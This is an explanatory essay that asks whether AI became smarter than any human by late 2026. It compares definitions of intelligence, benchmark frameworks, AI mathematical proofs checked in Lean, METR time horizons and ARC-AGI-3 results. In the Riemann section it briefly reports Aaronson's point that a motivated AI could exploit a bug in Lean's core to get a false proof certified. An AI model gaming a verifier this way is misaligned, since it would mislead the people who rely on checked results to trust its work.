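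It is hard to find an AI researcher or professional forecaster who responded to the Davos remark itself, and the existing replies are to other statements. Marcus wrote about the forecasts of 2022, April 2024 and August 2026. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind disagreed with Musk in an August interview with Royle (2026), *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, but about his prediction that money won't matter by 2036. In her view, nobody actually knows.

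### The Economist's challenge

Minton Beddoes challenged Musk much more in July than Fink had in January, but she did not press him on his dates. When he said that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, she asked, "Five years?" He said that was roughly his guess, and she moved on to what daily life would be like. She did not ask how he had arrived at the number or mention the failed forecast for 2025.

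She pressed him on the consequences instead. Musk had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, so she asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it carried the same risk. He said yes, and added that nobody could do anything about it anyway. When he proposed that the US Treasury send people cheques once AI had taken their jobs, she objected that this would cause inflation. Musk replied that machines would produce so much that prices would fall. They also argued about his control of SpaceX and, at greatest length, about immigration and crime in Europe, including his prediction of civil war in Britain.

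Marcus named the interviewer as one of the few journalists who challenge AI executives. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* made the same point more bluntly, contrasting her with podcasters who admire Musk and don't ask for specifics. Within days Musk had called her "a traitor", according to The London Economic's *Toys out the pram! Elon Musk brands journalist ‘a traitor’* (2026). Her interview was tough on his politics and economics, but she asked only a two-word question about his date for AI.

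### Effects on markets, policy and debate

The forecast had no demonstrable effect on markets. Cryptopolitan described a turbulent week in which gold came close to $5,000 an ounce, and attributed the turbulence to geopolitical tension, slowing growth and technological change in general. SpaceX was not publicly traded in January. Tesla was, but any jump in its share price that afternoon could not have been attributed to Musk's three sentences about AI, because in the same half hour he gave dates for robotaxis, humanoid robots and European approval of Tesla's driving software, which all matter more directly to the company's earnings.

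No one has traced a law or government decision to the forecast. Later in the year, as Musk and Minton Beddoes discussed, the US government restricted the release of Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, over fears that the model's existing abilities would help hackers. Musk said that Amazon had alerted the White House.

The remark also seems to have faded quickly from public debate. When Minton Beddoes questioned Musk six months later, she had prepared by listening to years of his statements about AI. She confronted him with a podcast from about ten years earlier, his 2023 call for a slowdown and a 2025 conversation with Senator Ted Cruz, but never mentioned Davos.

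Musk's tone changed after the major AI proofs in mathematics that autumn. In January he had said AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and in November he posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", though he may not have meant it literally. It is unclear whether his critics softened, because Quartz published its criticism in January and Marcus published his in early September, before most of those proofs appeared.

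## What would count as AI smarter than any human?

"Taller than any human" has only one meaning, because height is a single number. "Smarter than any human" has several, because people are smart in different ways, and Musk did not say at Davos which meaning he had in mind. At least four readings are possible:

1. Some AI beats every human in at least one demanding field.
2. One AI system does better overall than any single person, given some weighting of fields.
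3. One AI system matches or beats the best specialist in every intellectual field.
4. One AI system matches or beats the best specialist in every field, including those that need physical skill.

Reading 1 is the easiest to satisfy, and if a field can be as narrow as a board game, AI satisfied it long before Davos. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by a Google DeepMind team (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), gives two examples: the chess program Stockfish, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. A forecast for 2026 makes sense under reading 1 only if the field is as broad as mathematics or law.

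Reading 2 is closest to everyday speech. People call a colleague the smartest person in the office even though the accountant knows more about tax. They are weighing many abilities at once, usually without saying how.

Under reading 3, the AI must outperform career specialists in every field. This is much easier to refute than to confirm, because one field in which a human specialist still does better is enough to refute it, while confirming it would mean checking every field. Reading 4 adds physical work such as cooking and plumbing, so the AI would also need a very good robot body.

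Musk came closest to a definition in his April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen. Tangermann reported in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter* that Musk said AGI was probably coming "next year, within two years" if you define it as "smarter than the smartest human". This definition fits reading 2 because it compares the AI with one person and assumes that people can be ranked. The Davos wording is nearly the same, so reading 2 is its most natural interpretation too.

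Marcus understood the 2024 forecast as reading 3, partly because he thought the wording on Joe Rogan's podcast a month earlier was slightly clearer. But the tasks he then listed as beyond AI included cleaning an unfamiliar house and riding a mountain bike along forest trails, which matter only under reading 4. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists another demanding standard, a definition of AGI under which an AI must perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

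Musk's August 2026 phrase, "anything digital" at a superhuman level, is close to reading 3. But "superhuman" means beating specialists, whereas reading 3 also allows matching them, and digital work is narrower than intellectual work. Cross-examining a witness and teaching a class of seven-year-olds, for example, are intellectual work done in person. The August forecast excluded physical work, so Musk cannot have meant reading 4. He probably didn't mean it at Davos either, where he gave humanoid robots a separate timetable.

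### A worked example

Suppose an AI and three people take tests in four fields, each scored out of 100. The people are a mathematician, a lawyer and a novelist who used to practise law. All the scores are invented.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Fiction | Average, equal weights | Average, law and fiction 40% each, the others 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 98 | 96 | 80 | 50 | 81.0 | 71.4 |
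| Mathematician | 95 | 85 | 30 | 40 | 62.5 | 46.0 |
| Lawyer | 40 | 20 | 92 | 70 | 55.5 | 70.8 |
| Novelist | 45 | 30 | 75 | 95 | 61.3 | 75.5 |

The AI beats all three people in mathematics and programming, so it is smarter than any of them under reading 1. With equal weights, it also wins under reading 2, scoring 81 to the mathematician's 62.5. It fails under reading 3 because the lawyer beats it by 12 points in law and the novelist beats it by 45 in fiction.

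The last column changes the result under reading 2. If law and fiction count for 40% each, the novelist wins by 75.5 to 71.4 with the same test scores. The novelist moves ahead once law and fiction together make up more than about 75% of the weight. Neither set of weights is wrong, since a software company would probably prefer the first and a publisher of legal thrillers the second.

Reading 3 involves no averaging, so changing the weights cannot affect whether an AI passes it. An AI that passed reading 3 would also come top, or tie for top, under reading 2 with any weights. But an AI could pass reading 2 without being the best in any field. For example, an AI that scored 84 in all four fields would have the highest average in the table under equal weights.

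The choice of weights matters less when psychologists compare people. As Chollet notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor common to these results *g*, for general intelligence. AI models can be far more uneven, with excellent results in one area and very poor ones in another, so a single score leaves out more about a model than it would about a person.

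### Who sets the weights?

Deriving the weights from mathematics is one way to avoid arguing over them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person. An environment is anything the agent can act in, and it sends the agent observations and rewards.

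Their simplest example is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

Legg and Hutter then defined the universal intelligence of an agent, π, as:

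Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ

V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The formula counts only environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward can never exceed 1. The cap on reward keeps scores comparable. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description. The formula defines an agent's intelligence as its expected reward summed over all these environments, with simpler ones counting more.

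This amounts to reading 2 with the weights fixed in advance. Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decisions but rejects that justification. The formula is also hard to apply, because no program can calculate K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness conceded that building a usable test from it "is not straightforward" and offered an approximate version. Even a perfect version would be an odd way to settle Musk's forecast, because the smartest person alive would have to play an enormous number of simple artificial games against a chatbot, and the winner might still be bad at law.

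*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. It divides those skills into ten abilities, with weights chosen by hand at 10% each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability has its own tasks, adapted from tests for people, and a score of 100% means AGI. The paper has 33 authors, among them Marcus, and gives scores for two OpenAI models.

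| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
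| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A typical memory question asks what the user discussed with someone the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the total score could mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommended reporting the score for each ability, and they accepted that other weights could be just as reasonable.

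Each ability counts for at most 10% of the total, and the mathematics tasks run from arithmetic to calculus, so a model that already has full marks in mathematics would gain nothing by proving a famous theorem. An AI could therefore satisfy reading 1 of Musk's forecast with a modest total.

The published scores are also out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used scores from the 2025 paper. The 57% figure describes a model from 2025, so it doesn't measure where AI stood at the end of 2026. In October 2025, however, Hendrycks and colleagues said they considered a score of 100% unlikely within the next year.

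### Which humans should the AI have to beat?

Hendrycks and colleagues' scale compares AI with a well-educated adult, a much lower standard than the smartest person alive, so even a score of 100% would not show that Musk was right. They treat superintelligence as a separate and higher target.

Morris and colleagues rate an AI by its performance compared with people who have the relevant skill, and by its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do. A comparison of English writing, for instance, includes only literate, fluent adults. The table gives their thresholds and their examples of narrow systems, which do one kind of task.

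| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

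In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of the day, including ChatGPT, at level 1 for general systems and left the higher general levels empty. A level 5 narrow system satisfies reading 1. A level 5 general system, which they call artificial superintelligence, comes close to reading 3, but it has to beat the best people, not just match them, and only on most tasks instead of all. They declined to say what share "most" should be, but expected it to be very high and below 100%, because people with general intelligence are not good at everything either.

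The step from level 4 to level 5 is much larger than it looks. If a million adults have a skill, an AI at the 99th percentile is still worse than 10,000 of them. To be smarter than "any human", as Musk forecast, it would have to be better than all one million.

Generality is the less precise half of the scheme because it has only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of breadth, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). More levels might help describe the invented AI in the worked example, which beats everyone in two of the four fields and so fits neither category well.

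In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team published a more detailed proposal. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide thinking into ten faculties:

- eight basic ones: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
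- two that combine them: problem solving and social cognition

One test would give the same tasks to an AI and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each mental faculty, the result would be the percentage of those adults the AI outperforms.

They published profiles of imaginary models but no scores for real ones, and said that good tests were still missing for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. Their framework is the most careful of the recent ones, but it is designed to answer a different question from Musk's. An AI at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would match almost everyone in a sample of ordinary adults, but that sample is unlikely to include the world's best mathematician.

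Burnell and colleagues considered a stronger test, in which the AI would have to equal the highest human score in every faculty. They noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. Adding one exceptional person to a large sample can raise the maximum while barely changing the average. Musk's forecast is about the maximum, so a test of it would have to compare AI with the best people in each field, as a chess match against the world champion does, rather than with a random sample.

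### Skill or speed of learning?

All of these tests except the universal formula mostly measure what a system can already do. Chollet, whose timetable for science Musk later called "conservative", argues that skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by building in knowledge beforehand or supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. By this definition, if two systems begin with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for the same number of hours, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent.

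The difficulty of the tasks matters too. A test that closely resembles the training material doesn't reveal much, and Chollet measures the difference as follows:

Generalization difficulty = H(solution | training solution) ÷ H(solution)

H(solution) is the length of the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that can produce such a solution from the simplest program that was perfect in training. If a good solution takes 1,000 bits and a 200-bit program can produce it from the training solution, the difficulty is 0.2. If the training solution already works on the test, the difficulty is zero, and success doesn't show an ability to handle anything new.

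On this view, an AI trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime could pass reading 3 by beating every specialist and still be less intelligent than a child who learns a new game in ten minutes. If an AI did outperform every specialist, few people would call a forecast false for that reason. But the objection is stronger against reading 1, where a company can focus its training on a single field.

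Chollet also rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter tried to build. Human intelligence is specialized. People are good at finding a short route between a few points on a map, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. So he thinks researchers should choose a range of tasks that people care about and accept that the value of each task is subjective. His definition also needs weights, and he offers no neutral way to set them.

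He based the ARC-AGI benchmarks on the definition. Their puzzles are designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorizing or by trying every possible answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out two drawbacks. The puzzles may measure a talent for that type of puzzle more than general intelligence, and the comparison is with an ordinary person facing something new. A perfect score would therefore not show that an AI was smarter than the smartest human.

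Legg worked on the 2007 formula, the 2023 levels and the 2026 framework, moving from a scale that made no reference to people to percentiles of human performance. No single definition has replaced the others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people defining it differently.

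### Rules for a test

Even people who agree on a reading would have to settle some practical matters before they could test it.

**One model or many.** Readings 2, 3 and 4 require a single system, but modern AI products often combine several models with search engines and other tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, because outsiders can seldom separate the parts and customers use them together. That seems right, provided the product chooses its own tools. Picking the best of three companies' products for each field after seeing the results would treat separate systems as one.

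An AI that repairs a program in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both succeed. Cost matters too, so Marcus and Brundage set a budget for each task in their bet. Some limit is necessary because, as Legg and Hutter observed, trying a vast number of possible solutions can eventually work without much intelligence. The number of attempts also needs a limit. An AI that finds one brilliant proof in a thousand tries has done something remarkable, but a specialist who is right nine times out of ten may still be the better mathematician for most purposes.

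An expert who writes the instructions for an AI, throws out its bad answers and suggests the next step is doing part of the work. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL·E 2 at their expert level but thought many users would get only competent results from it, because good instructions were hard to write. A test of Musk's forecast should let a person set the task but not steer the AI through it.

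The comparison also needs a rule about which tools the human can use. Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the AI, since a memory test means little if only one side can search the internet. But if those tools include AI, the system has to beat a specialist using a similar system. "Smarter than any human" most naturally means smarter than any human working without AI.

**Unreleased models.** Musk said that "we might have AI" smarter than any human, so a model would not have to be on sale to count. Morris and colleagues likewise hold that demonstrating the required abilities is enough for AGI, even if legal or safety concerns prevent a model's release. Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it, so an unreleased model can publicly satisfy reading 1. Readings 2 and 3 require results from many fields, which only the company can produce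 until it gives independent testers access.

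## In which fields does AI now outperform the best people?

Musk's forecast is easiest to satisfy if it means only that some AI beats every human in one demanding field. By December 2026 there was plenty of evidence on that, but it supports different conclusions. An AI that proves a theorem after mathematicians have failed for 167 years has done something no person had managed. An AI that outscores programmers hired by a testing organisation is better than typical experts, but the world's best programmer might still beat it. An AI that only matches people's work faster or for less money is very useful, but few would call it smarter.

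### What AI could do in January 2026

When Musk spoke at Davos, AI's best-known success in mathematics was in a high-school competition. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the world's best high-school students, as the blogger djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Olympiad problems have known answers, and AI had a much thinner record on problems nobody had solved. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the first even "somewhat famous" open problem solved by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, was the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI announced that result in May, four months after Davos.

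Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the leading model in mid-January. It succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. Human engineers could do most of these tasks, so a model that failed half of them did not rival the best engineers.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, roughly one number in every ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains the hypothesis by imagining that each whole number x has an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up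 to n never differs from the average number this would produce by much more than √n.

Up to one million, for example, the lottery produces about 78,627 primes on average, and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is 129, well below √1,000,000, which is 1,000. No number of examples like this could prove the hypothesis, because it covers every n. Mathematicians usually state it in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. In this form, the hypothesis is that, apart from known exceptions at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only on the critical line, where the real part is exactly 1/2.

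On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, instead of as a paper in English. Williams thought this was probably more Lean than people had ever written. Mathematicians like Lean because a tiny error can invalidate a proof that its author thought was finished, and Lean spares them much of the rechecking (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026).

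A valid proof in Lean may prove something other than the advertised theorem. The volunteers behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, checked both the steps and the statement, and certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in number theory had vetted, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

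Andrew Sutherland of MIT started checking the proof on the day of its release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check the whole proof on 80 processor threads. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the verdicts came from the checkers, which are ordinary programs that anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run again.

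Aaronson pointed out that bugs in Lean's core once allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof were built to rule this out, and each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Aaronson also noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several results without one had failed.

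Alpöge contributed much more than the question. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that he had been working towards combining two quite different ideas, which already fitted together in a simplified "toy" problem. He then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

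He gave one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for systems of functions that behave rather like whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, meaning that a function can be zero several times over at one point, as x² is at x = 0. Differentiating the function reveals multiplicity, but whole numbers can't be differentiated in any obvious way. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to one million. Alpöge expected that line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

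They also had a head start. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI released a large batch of AI results, and ends on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis. Aaronson notes that by then AI had already proved that the zeros in question lie within 3/8 of the critical line.

The proof supports the claim that AI is better than the best person, but with caveats. An expert chose the approach and steered the early work, so the proof was a team achievement. Alpöge was also praising his employer's product in the week the company sold shares to the public. Still, no group of people working without AI had a finished proof, and Alpöge did not describe himself as the stronger partner at the end.

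Alessandro Maria Masullo may have come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis alone. He has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI assistance, and Williams reports that he had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Masullo says the draft is far from ready. If the proof turns out to be right, AI will have been faster than the best human on the Riemann hypothesis, but the problem will not have been beyond human ability.

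### Hundreds of other open problems

Results from the rest of the year make it hard to believe that AI succeeded with one famous theorem only because that theorem happened to suit it. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems, like the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November, but it drew little attention because Alpöge's other announcement came out the same day.

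OpenAI's October batch covered 372 problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the company's claims a few days later:

| | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Problems the model tried | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a full or partial result | 372, about 9% |
| Fully solved, of the 372 | 63%, about 234 |
| Solved in special cases only | 27%, about 100 |
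| With a complete Lean certificate | 42%, about 156 |
| Withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Repaired by 10 October | 14 |

Williams counts 706 results in the release, so people evidently count them in different ways. On either count, a success rate of about 9% is extraordinary, because mathematicians had left all of these problems open. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They also noted that a handful of repairs is normal for research at this level.

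People seem to have contributed very little to these results beyond choosing the problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost all of them came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt. Outsiders can't fully check this because the company published the prompts for only ten of them.

Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. A mathematician can spend years on one open problem, so AI was faster and far cheaper, as well as getting further.

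Some specialists were impressed by the quality of the ideas as well as the quantity. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote that two of OpenAI's solutions used his favourite trick, on problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Tim Santens had considered another result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction".

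To estimate the overall rate of progress, djbinder ranked open problems in early December by how often papers mention them, then checked which had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the entire period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

Ranking problems by mentions makes it harder to fill the list with questions that AI is good at, provided the mentions predate the solutions. But it measures fame more than difficulty, and a famous problem may have stayed unsolved only because nobody had spent a month on it. The figure of 32 also isn't a count of problems AI solved alone, because djbinder's wave includes people who relied heavily on AI.

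djbinder also looked into the suspicion that AI mostly wins by finding counterexamples, which a computer can do by trying enormous numbers of cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results. They made up a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The October batch fits this pattern, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results, or 21%.

No mathematician has ever solved open problems at this rate across so many areas. AI is now better than the best person at finding proofs of statements that someone has already written down, though many mathematicians would add that their subject is about understanding as well as proof.

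### The exponential time hypothesis

A case from theoretical computer science involved less human help. The exponential time hypothesis was a 27-year-old conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions with up to three parts, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition.

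Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n attempts, which is about a billion for 30 variables and doubles with each variable added. Cleverer methods exist, but the hypothesis was that none of them could escape exponential growth in the worst case, as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarizes it. More exactly, the hypothesis was that for some constant c greater than zero, no method can solve every puzzle in 2^(cn) steps. Computer scientists used this assumption to show that many other problems must be hard too.

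On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that the hypothesis was false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that takes 2^o(n) steps, which is fewer than 2^(cn) for any positive c, however small, once n is large enough. The method also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether any exist. It does not settle P versus NP, because 2^o(n) can still grow faster than any fixed power of n.

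Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October, after producing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with "no human input". Staff then worked with Claude to make the paper easier to read. Anthropic is the only source for this account, but OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result at about the same time, so luck seems an unlikely explanation.

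Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) criticizes the checking of Anthropic's Lean proof, because AI models wrote the proof and other copies of the same models reviewed it. Models also compared the Lean version with the printed one. The criticism is fair about whether the two versions match, but it doesn't affect the steps of the proof, which Lean checks mechanically.

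Novaknown also objected that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one in its paper. This is true but matters little here, because any bound below exponential is enough to refute the hypothesis. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider examined the Lean statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly expresses such a bound. By late November there was also a simpler refutation, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

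OpenAI's method won't help anyone solve puzzles faster. Szeider calculated that even its better version tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The AI outdid people at theory, which is what the best theorists in this field compete at. The result supports the claim that AI is "better than the best person" at proving results about 3-SAT, and does so more clearly than the Riemann proof supports its own case, because, according to Anthropic, no expert steered the model to the idea.

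### Software and AI research

Most programming has no equivalent of a famous unsolved problem, so researchers compare AI with people on ordinary tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how hard each task is by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, because models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer. A simple curve of this kind is:

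Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, whatever b is. A model with a horizon of five hours and a b of 1 would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 75 minutes, and at 20% of tasks that take 20 hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not the time the AI spends on it, which may be a few minutes.

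The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and about five hours when Musk spoke at Davos. Cotra wrote that by early March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR then added harder tasks. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

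The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by a typical difference between people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

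Doublings of the time horizon also don't all mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The rise since March 2025 began at about an hour, above that easier range.

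On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who took the same tests. These people are good professionals but not the world's best programmers, so the result supports only the claim that models are better than typical experts. It also applies mainly to tasks with a clear right answer, and models did less well on METR's tasks that call for judgment. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in code and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

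Everyday work at AI companies is messier than METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI with METR-style horizons that Naam estimated from other benchmark scores. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison depends on a conversion between benchmarks, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large. A model that beats a professional at a neatly described 10-hour task may still need a lot of help with that professional's actual job.

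AI seems to be speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November. METR found that the capabilities of the company's models were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It attributed most of the increase, with some doubt, to AI's own contribution to the research. Readers cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

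Even if the doubling is exactly right, it is evidence that researchers with AI get more done in a month, not that any model is a better AI researcher than the best person. A laboratory could double its pace by giving every scientist a tireless assistant who was a worse researcher than any of them.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Knowledge picked up in training helps a model with both mathematics and programming, whereas Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks test how well it handles something new. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, but the leading AI models scored under 1%.

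Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, a result ARC Prize verified. It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The setup is the software that presents the game to a model and passes on its moves, and a good one can make up for some of the model's weaknesses. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's review of the model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

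The adapted setup matters less if the test is meant to measure a whole AI product rather than the model alone. But people adapted the setup for the AI, and a person playing an unfamiliar game gets no such help. On the standard setup, AI had not matched the human baseline by the end of November.

Astra's perfect score supports, at most, the claim that it matched the people who solved the games, which is a weaker claim than "better than typical experts". Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the benchmark could not show that an AI learns new rules better than the quickest human learner, even if one did.

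## What can people still do better than AI?

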